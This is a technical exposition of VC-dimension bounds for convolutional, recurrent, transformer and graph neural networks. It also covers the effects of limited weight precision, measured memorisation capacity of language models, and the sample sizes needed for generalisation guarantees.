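Higher image resolution usually means more pixels, not finer grey values. In a fully connected network, each extra pixel adds first-layer weights, and the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, and its VC dimension grows at most logarithmically with the number of pixels. Recurrent networks also reuse their weights, but with most activations their VC dimension grows in proportion to the length of the input, because each step acts as another layer.

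### Doubling the side of an image

The table compares two ReLU networks for greyscale images, a fully connected one with three hidden layers of 100 units each and a convolutional one with three layers of 32 channels each. Each channel applies one filter of 3 by 3 pixels at every position. The output unit adds up all values in the last layer and compares the sum with a threshold.

| Pixels per side | Fully connected: weights | Fully connected: VC bound | Convolutional: weights | Convolutional: units | Convolutional: VC bound |
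|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 98,801 | 5.9 million | 18,817 | 75,000 | 1.19 million |
| 224 | 5,038,001 | 327 million | 18,817 | 4.8 million | 1.49 million |
| 448 | 20,090,801 | 1,304 million | 18,817 | 19.3 million | 1.59 million |

Going from 224 to 448 pixels a side multiplies the first bound by four and raises the second by 7%.

Tighter upper bounds would not remove the difference. With 100 ReLU units in its first layer, the fully connected network can imitate 50 threshold units, so by the slab construction it can shatter a set containing 50 images per pixel. Its VC dimension is therefore at least 2.5 million at 224 pixels a side and 10 million at 448, more than the convolutional network can reach at either size.

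### The count with shared weights

The convolutional bound comes from the same layer-by-layer count used for ordinary ReLU networks. Let P be the number of pixels, L the number of convolutional layers, kᵢ the number of channels in layer i, and Wᵢ the number of weights and biases up to layer i, with each shared weight counted once.

1. Layer i has one unit for every channel and pixel, so m images produce mPkᵢ totals. Each is a polynomial of degree i in Wᵢ variables.
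2. By the sign-pattern lemma, these totals split each earlier region of weight space into at most 2(2em · iPkᵢ/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ parts. Sharing leaves the exponent unchanged, and P appears only in the base.
3. Within a region, the output for each image is one polynomial of degree L in all W variables. This adds a factor of 2(2emL/W)^W.
4. Solving for m as before gives

   m ≤ L + 1 + (ΣWᵢ + W) · log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)), where R = P(k₁ + 2k₂ + … + Lk_L) + L.

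Quadrupling the number of pixels adds about 2 to the logarithm. If the network in the table used separate filters at every position, it would have more than 900 million weights for a 224 × 224 image, and the exponents would grow with image size.

Sepliarskaia, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks*, carry out this count for a wider class of networks, which can also reuse filters in rotated positions. Their upper bound is of order WL log W + WL log P. (The statement of their theorem leaves out the factors 1, 2, …, L in R, although the proof includes them. This changes the logarithm by at most log₂ L.)

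They also prove a lower bound, which is of the order of the larger of WL log(W/L) and W log P. The second term comes from images that list all their own possible labellings. Here are two such images with four pixels each:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Image B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The network applies a narrow bump function to every pixel and adds up the results. A bump at grey value 3 responds only to image A, one at 2 only to image B, one at 4 to both and one at 1 to neither. Moving the bump therefore produces all four labellings. In general, one bump shatters log₂ P images, and each further bump can shatter another log₂ P images using a separate range of grey values. Sepliarskaia and colleagues count four parameters per bump. Counting all weights and biases gives about 12, which changes only the constant.

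This construction needs a different grey value for almost every pixel, so it does not work for large 8-bit images. For real-valued pixels, it shows that the logarithmic growth does occur. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of up to L in the log P term. This factor is small for the networks Sepliarskaia and colleagues have in mind, which have around seven layers.

Many image classifiers take the largest value over all positions instead of the sum. Kohler and Walter (2022), in *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model*, handle the maximum by adding one comparison for every pair of positions. An image with λ pixels per side has fewer than λ⁴ such pairs, so λ⁴ replaces λ² inside the logarithm. For fixed filter sizes and numbers of channels, they obtain a bound of order L² log(Lλ), which agrees with the bound above because W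 is then proportional to L. Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2020) used the same count for rectangular images in *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers*.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks for Texture Classification* (2016) gives an earlier bound, which it presents as the first of its kind, of order c⁴q⁴s^(2L−2)/L² for c channels in total, filter size q and subsampling factor s. When s = 2, each additional layer multiplies s^(2L−2) by four, so the bound grows exponentially with depth, whereas the later bounds for ReLU networks grow only polynomially.

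### Vectors or images as input

*Press Start to Charge* (Ghahtarani, Cousineau and colleagues, 2026) uses these bounds to choose an input format for networks that schedule electric car charging over T time slots. A fully connected network receives the load in each slot as a vector, while a convolutional network receives the same schedule as an image whose width is proportional to T. The paper concludes that the VC term in the error bound grows as T log T for vectors and as log T for images.

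For the fully connected network, they quote a VC dimension of order W log W, which omits the depth factor in WL log W. The growth with T is still correct because their number of layers is fixed, but the omission would matter when comparing networks of different depths. They also treat upper bounds as exact growth rates. The ranking is still correct, because the fully connected network's VC dimension grows at least linearly with T (a single unit with T inputs already has VC dimension T + 1), while the convolutional network's grows at most logarithmically.

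The ranking concerns only one part of the error bound. The other part is the training error, which may be higher for a class with a small VC dimension. In the experiments, the network that combined image input with simple left, right and down moves consistently outperformed the vector-based ones, but this evidence is separate from the VC argument.

### Recurrent networks: length becomes depth

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. At each step, its units compute new values from the current element and their own previous values, always with the same W weights. The label is the sign of the output after the last step. Unrolling the network means copying its units once for each step. For a sequence of length T, this gives a feedforward network with T layers that share the same W weights.

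The bounds in the next table are from Koiran and Sontag's *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They leave out constant factors, and W includes the adjustable starting values of the units.

| Activation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log(T/W) | the smaller of WT log(WT) and W² + W log(WT) |
| Polynomial of degree 2 or more | WT | WT |
| Piecewise polynomial | WT | W²T |
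| Sigmoid | WT | W⁴T² |

For linear units, the upper bound is only of order W log T. Koiran and Sontag expected upper bounds from unrolling to be far too large, because most are derived without using the fact that the layers share weights. They were surprised that the lower bounds were so similar to the upper bounds.

The proof of the lower bound WT uses bit extraction. The starting values of v units store v binary numbers, and the network shifts each number by one digit at every step. Each shattered sequence is zero except at one step j, where it equals i, and the network outputs digit j of number i. A network with 1,402 weights shatters 10,000 such sequences of length 102. Extracting more digits only requires a longer input, whereas a feedforward network needs new layers for each further digit.

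For ReLU units, the layer-by-layer count improves the upper bound from W²T to order WT log(UT), where U is the number of units. The totals at each step are polynomials in the same W variables, so each of the T steps adds W to the exponent in the count. Pairs of ReLU units can imitate the threshold and linear units in the lower-bound construction, so the lower bound of order WT also applies, and the upper and lower bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor.

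Threshold networks again behave differently, because U threshold units have only 2^U possible states. Since m sequences contain at most mT different elements, a table with at most 2^U · mT entries per unit determines the network's behavior on these sequences, however often each entry is used. Counting the possible tables gives an upper bound on the VC dimension of order WU + W log(WT), which is at most W² + W log(WT).

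If the elements come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1, the table has at most a constant times 2^U entries per unit, and the bound no longer depends on T. The lower bound W log(T/W) is consistent with this because its sequences use the values 2t and 2t + 1 at step t, so longer sequences need finer inputs. The VC dimension of a recurrent threshold network can therefore keep growing with sequence length only if the input resolution grows too.

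### Transformers

A transformer processes all elements of a sequence, called tokens, in parallel. In each layer, every position computes a score for each position it can see, then averages information from those positions using the scores. An ordinary feedforward network then processes the result. The weights are the same at every position, so W does not depend on the sequence length T.

In practice, the averages use softmax weights, which contain exponentials. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, avoid the exponentials by studying hard attention, where each position reads only from the positions with the highest score. For L layers with ReLU units, they prove an upper bound of order WL log(TW) and a lower bound of order WL log(TW/L).

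The upper bound adds the comparisons between scores to the layer-by-layer count. Each of T positions compares up to T²/2 pairs of scores in each of at most about W attention heads, adding on the order of WT³ polynomials per layer and input. Once the signs of these polynomials are fixed, each position reads from known positions, and the output is again a polynomial in the weights. The factor T³ adds only 3 log T to the logarithm. With a billion weights, going from a thousand to a million tokens increases log(TW) by about 25%.

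The lower bound resembles the one for images. The input lists all possible strings of about log₂ T labels, and the weights determine which string the network looks up. Repeating the lookup in every layer, for a number of groups proportional to W, yields WL log T labels. The lower bound for convolutional networks lacks this factor of L.

A language model reuses its weights for each token it generates, as a recurrent network does at each step. But if the training examples include all T′ intermediate tokens, Yang and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for a fixed accuracy grows only as WL log((T + T′)W). The learner can then check each step separately, so the T′ steps do not multiply the bound as additional layers would.

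Much less is known about softmax attention. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a fixed-size transformer is at most of order T⁴, where T is the sequence length. Computing attention scores between all pairs of positions involves on the order of T² exponentials, and the bound from Khovanskii's theorem grows with the square of this number, as it does for sigmoid networks. The paper's lower bound is of order T, and its proof relies on choosing a different positional encoding (the numbers that mark each token's place) for every labelling.

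Even the T⁴ bound implies that a transformer of fixed size cannot produce every labelling of long strings that depends only on how often each of six symbols occurs. A string of length T has about T⁵/120 possible combinations of counts, and these can be labelled in any way. A transformer that could produce all these labellings would therefore have a VC dimension of at least order T⁵, which exceeds the bound when T is large.

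### Graphs

Graph neural networks label whole graphs, such as molecules. Each layer combines every node's values with those of its neighbours, using the same weights at all nodes. According to *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), one of the earliest VC bounds for these networks, from 2018, closely resembles the bounds for recurrent networks.

*VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* gives an upper bound of order W²L²N²d² for graph neural networks with sigmoid and similar activations, where N is the largest number of nodes in a graph and d is the number of values per node. Copying the network for every node and layer gives roughly LNd units, so the bound has the same form as Karpinski and Macintyre's (WU)². Doubling N quadruples the bound.

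With piecewise linear activations, the layer-by-layer count puts the number of nodes, N, inside the logarithm, as it does the number of pixels. *WL meet VC* (2023) shows that the number of distinguishable nodes can replace N. The standard Weisfeiler–Leman test distinguishes nodes by giving them different colours if their surroundings differ. Nodes with the same colour have identical values in every layer, so they add no new polynomials. In a ring of identical atoms, all nodes share one colour, so making the ring larger does not raise the bound.

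### Inputs of unlimited size

All these bounds assume a maximum input size. Without one, even very small networks can have infinite VC dimension. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) proves this for graph networks with one layer and a single parameter. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves it for softmax transformers with a fixed number of parameters. The proof varies only one parameter, θ, which gives the element at position j of a sequence of length T an attention weight proportional to e^(θj/T). For any n, there are n sufficiently long sequences that the transformer can label in every possible way as θ varies.

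These results hold for weights of any size and outputs arbitrarily close to the decision threshold. Yang and colleagues point to earlier work that limits the size of the weights and takes the scale of the outputs into account. Its bounds on the number of training examples needed do not depend on sequence length.

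## Limited weight precision, measured capacity and sample sizes

Most of the bounds so far apply to networks whose weights can be any real number. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or fewer. A network with W weights of b bits each has a VC dimension of at most bW, whatever its activation, depth or input resolution. The proof applies Goldberg and Jerrum's count of binary digits to all the weights. There are at most 2^(bW) weight settings, and shattering m inputs takes 2^m different classifiers, so m ≤ bW.

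The table compares this bound with the earlier ones for networks with 10 inputs.

| Network | W | Real weights | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers of 100 ReLU units | 21,401 | 893,000 | 342,000 | 86,000 |
| 99 hidden layers of 14 ReLU units | 20,749 | 25 million | 332,000 | 83,000 |
| 3 hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units | 21,401 | 4.15 × 10^13 | 342,000 | 86,000 |

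With limited weight precision, the bound is the same for ReLU and sigmoid units and does not depend on depth. The class that labels x by the sign of sin(ax) has infinite VC dimension for real a, but it shatters at most 16 points if a is a 16-bit number. For very small networks, the older bounds for real weights can still be lower. The bound for the ReLU network with 13 weights is 178 for real weights and 208 for 16-bit weights.

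The count must include everything that training can adjust. For example, if every group of 32 four-bit weights shares a 16-bit scale factor, the bound is 4.5W.

### Bit extraction runs out of digits

Depth raises the VC dimension of ReLU networks because additional layers can extract more bits from each weight, but a b-bit weight has only b bits to extract.

Take a million parameters and stored numbers of 16 digits. Two of the blocks that extract eight digits each are enough, which makes 13 layers in all. The network then has room for 990,170 stored numbers and shatters 15.8 million points. The limit bW is 16 million, so further layers could add about 1%. With real weights and 503 layers, the same number of parameters was enough for 536 million points. (The roughly 10,000 weights that do the extracting need somewhat more than 16 bits, because the ramps have slopes of up to 2^18. This hardly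 changes the limit.)

Depth therefore still matters for 16-bit weights, but only up to about a dozen layers in this example. Shallower networks can't extract all the digits.

### Weights of plus or minus one

Mertens and Engel (1996), in *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights*, studied the extreme case of a single threshold unit whose N weights are each +1 or −1. If the threshold is fixed at zero, the unit's VC dimension is at most N by the counting argument.

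The unit's VC dimension depends on which inputs are allowed, and it reaches N if they may contain zeros. Each of the N unit vectors then picks out one weight, whose sign is the label, so the unit can label these vectors in every possible way. A unit with real weights and a threshold of zero also has VC dimension N, so cutting the weights down to one bit does not reduce the VC dimension here.

If every input coordinate is +1 or −1, the weighted sum includes all N weights, each added or subtracted, so no input can isolate a single weight. Mertens and Engel found the exact VC dimension for small N by checking every possible set of inputs.

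| N | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | at least 13 | at least 17 | at least 24 |

For larger N the search is infeasible, since the number of cases grows as 2^(N²). The lower bounds come from sets of inputs that are as close to perpendicular as possible. Such sets are rare, so random sampling would have badly underestimated the VC dimension. When random inputs were added one at a time, the unit stopped shattering the set at about N/2 points on average.

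Small networks of these units can also reach the limit. For example, three units with seven one-bit weights each (21 in total), followed by a majority vote, shatter 21 points.

### How much trained networks memorise

Training may never find the weights that these constructions use. Several groups have therefore measured how much trained networks actually store.

In *How much can language models memorize?*, first posted in 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style language models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 · 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model gives the sequence a probability of 2^(−100), encoding it with the model takes only 100 bits, and the other 604 count as memorised. The total memorised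 across the data set rises with the size of the data set until it reaches the model's capacity.

The measured capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83 bits per parameter, about 12% of the bits in their weights. The study as a whole covers hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter. The value was only 3.04 after 16,000 training steps and was still rising slowly at 256,000, so the measured capacity depends partly on how long the model is trained. They also found that LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At equal size, adapters on the feedforward layers stored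 about 50% more than adapters on the attention layers, so capacity does not depend only on the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of random tokens and found about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left this figure unchanged. Rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7, according to the 2024 version of the paper. Word-for-word recall is especially sensitive to rounding. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that a 410-million-parameter model with weights rounded to 4 bits lost nearly three quarters of its memorised passages but slightly less than half of its general capability.

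Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, used synthetic biographies to test whether training at low precision from the start avoids such losses. The table gives the bits each model stored as a share of what a 16-bit model of the same size stored. Ternary weights have three possible values.

| Weights | 2.5 million parameters | 50 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98% | 75% |
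| 4-bit | 89% | 32% |
| 3-bit | 66% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 6% |

The low figures are well below any storage limit and reflect a failure of training. A ternary weight can hold at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, but this limit is the same at every model size, and the larger 3-bit models even kept more than the 4-bit ones. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tracked the models during training and found that the larger ternary ones first stored the facts, then lost most of them after spending too long at certain learning rates. A different learning-rate schedule raised the capacity of the 50-million-parameter ternary model by a factor of 4.3.

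### Why memorised bits are not a VC dimension

Both quantities have the same upper limit, about bW, but they differ in several ways. The limit holds because random data can't be compressed, so a model with bW bits in its weights can't shorten the data's encoding by more than about bW bits.

The VC dimension is defined using the best possible set of inputs and any weights, including ones that no training method would find, whereas the experiments use typical data and the weights that training produces. A language model that memorises random text also has to store the text itself, while a network that shatters a set of inputs is given those inputs and only has to produce their labels. Every label must be right for shattering, but a count of memorised bits includes partial credit for a good guess.

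Song and Ye (2026) came closer to the VC setting in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* by training small transformers on fixed inputs with random labels. They measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure for random text, although the task, architecture and training all differ. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data to learn labels that fill 10% of the measured capacity, and about 3,100 passes for labels that fill 50%.

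Random-label experiments can provide evidence for a lower bound on the VC dimension. If a network can produce at least half of the 2^m labellings of some m inputs, its VC dimension is at least (m − 1)/2 by the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Mertens and Engel use the same relation for large networks. If a network fits random yes-or-no labels for 60,000 images in ten out of ten trials, its VC dimension is therefore very probably at least 30,000. If fewer than half of the labellings were possible, the chance of ten successes would be below one in a thousand.

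A network's failure to fit some labels does not establish an upper bound on its VC dimension. The training method may have missed weights that fit those labels, or the network may be able to fit every labeling of a different set of inputs of the same size.

### Sample sizes for two networks

With b-bit weights, the class of classifiers is finite, and the sample-size formulas have explicit constants. Zhao derives two such formulas for finite classes. Let η be the allowed probability of failure.

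- If some weight setting labels everything correctly and the learner finds one that fits all N training examples, its error on new inputs is at most ε once N ≥ (bW ln 2 + ln(1/η))/ε.
- Without this assumption, the training error of every classifier in the class is within ε of its true error once N ≥ ((bW + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η))/(2ε²).

The first formula follows from a union bound. A classifier with true error above ε gets all N examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). W weights of b bits each give at most 2^(bW) classifiers, so the probability that any classifier with true error above ε gets all N examples right is at most 2^(bW) · e^(−εN).

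The next table applies both formulas with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01. The small network has two inputs and three hidden units. The large one takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and has three hidden layers of 100 units.

| Network | W | Bits per weight | Examples if a perfect classifier exists | Examples in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13 | 16 | 1,490 | 7,470 |
| Small | 13 | 4 | 410 | 2,070 |
| Large | 98,801 | 16 | 11.0 million | 54.8 million |
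| Large | 98,801 | 4 | 2.7 million | 13.7 million |

The figures for the small network are realistic for a simple survey or sensor. The large network is tiny by current standards, but its guarantee requires millions of images. With 60,000 images and 16-bit weights, the first formula gives an upper bound of 1,826% on the error, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

The formula guarantees an error below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss on yes-or-no labels, only when there are at least 22 examples per weight for 16-bit weights, or about 1.4 for one-bit weights. It therefore gives no useful guarantee at any precision when there are more weights than examples.

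A better proof would not tighten the bound much if the bound must hold for every distribution. When the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, the learner may see only half of a shattered set. It then has to guess the labels of the rest, so its average error is at least 25%. Zhao likewise concludes that worst-case counting becomes informative only when the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of parameters.

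### Networks that fit random labels

Even on natural inputs, training can use enough of a network's capacity to fit random labels. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2017 by replacing the labels of real images with random ones. Zhao recounts that deep networks trained in the usual way fitted them almost perfectly, although their accuracy on new images stayed at chance level.

This rules out bounds based on Rademacher complexity as well as the VC bounds. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels on typical data rather than on the worst possible inputs. In Zhao's form of the bound, the gap between training error and true error is at most twice this complexity, plus a small term. A class that fits every random labelling can make errors on exactly the examples whose random sign is +1, about half of them. Its complexity is then about 1/2, so the bound on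 the gap is about 1.

Networks with the same architecture and training method made good predictions when trained on true labels and useless ones when trained on random labels. Any bound that distinguishes these cases must depend on something besides the architecture and training method, such as the labels or the learned weights.

### Bounds from weights, ranks and compression

Peter Bartlett had proposed using the size of the weights two decades earlier. His *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996) notes that networks often do well with far fewer examples than weights. It replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts a labelling only if the outputs clear their thresholds by at least a margin γ.

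For two-layer sigmoid networks with n inputs and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most A, Bartlett shows that the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most of order A²n/γ², up to logarithms. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units. Using it requires counting a training example as an error if the network's output is within γ of zero, even if the output has the right sign.

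Limiting the size of the weights also restricts bit extraction. A network can extract binary digit s of a number only if its output changes noticeably when the number changes by 2^(−s), which requires a slope of about 2^s. If the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to at most A and the activation has a slope of at most 1, a network with L layers has a slope of at most A^L. It can therefore extract only about L log₂ A digits, however wide it is.

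Bartlett's bound grows very quickly with depth, though. If the limit A applies to every unit in a network with L layers, the bound contains the factor (cA)^(L(L+1))/γ^(2L) for some constant c. With four layers, A = 2, γ = 0.5 and c = 1, this factor is about 270 million.

Later bounds use matrix norms and grow less steeply, but *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) describes them as still largely vacuous. The paper instead uses the observation that training tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. A k × k matrix of rank r has about 2kr degrees of freedom instead of k². For networks with L layers and weight matrices of rank exactly r, the paper obtains a sample size of order krL², ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the loss.

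The best bounds that count parameters give a sample size on the order of WL, the same product as in the VC dimension of ReLU networks. Since W is about k²L, this is about k²L². With a width of 1,000 and a rank of 10, the low-rank bound is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constants.

The counting argument for finite classes also applies to compressed networks. If a trained network can be compressed to K bits and still fit all the examples, K can replace bW in the first sample-size formula, provided the compression scheme was chosen before seeing the data. With 60,000 images, the formula guarantees an error of at most 10% only if K is at most about 8,650 bits. For the large network in the table, this is less than 0.09 bits per weight, so rounding the weights to 4 bits each is far too little compression.

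Ledent and colleagues nevertheless list several papers that obtain non-vacuous bounds for practical architectures through compression or related methods. Some of these papers choose a probability distribution over networks before training and measure how far training moves away from it. Zhao mentions bounds of this kind for networks that classify handwritten digits. All these bounds apply to the particular network that training produced, so we can't use them to predict how many examples an architecture will need.

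### Where VC bounds remain in use

Statisticians still use bounds of order WL when they can choose the size of the network. They let the network grow with the number of examples N, but slowly enough that the examples always outnumber the weights.

A ReLU network with W weights and L layers can approximate a target function with d inputs and smoothness s to a squared error of order (WL)^(−2s/d). The VC dimension is of order WL, so the error from having only N examples is of order WL/N, up to logarithms. A larger network reduces the first error and increases the second. The two are equal when WL is of order N^(d/(2s+d)), and the total squared error is then of order N^(−2s/(2s+d)).

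Ignoring constants, with two inputs, s = 2 and a million examples, WL should be around 100 and the squared error around 0.0001, so the bound is far from vacuous at this size.

*Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat, 2026) obtains exactly these exponents for one of its estimators. The paper uses ReLU networks to estimate how a treatment's outcomes would be distributed among people with given characteristics. The formula determines how fast the network may grow and how quickly the estimate improves with more data. Other work from 2025 and 2026 uses VC bounds in a similar way for physics-informed networks, and also to prove lower bounds on the number of weights a network needs to approximate smooth functions.
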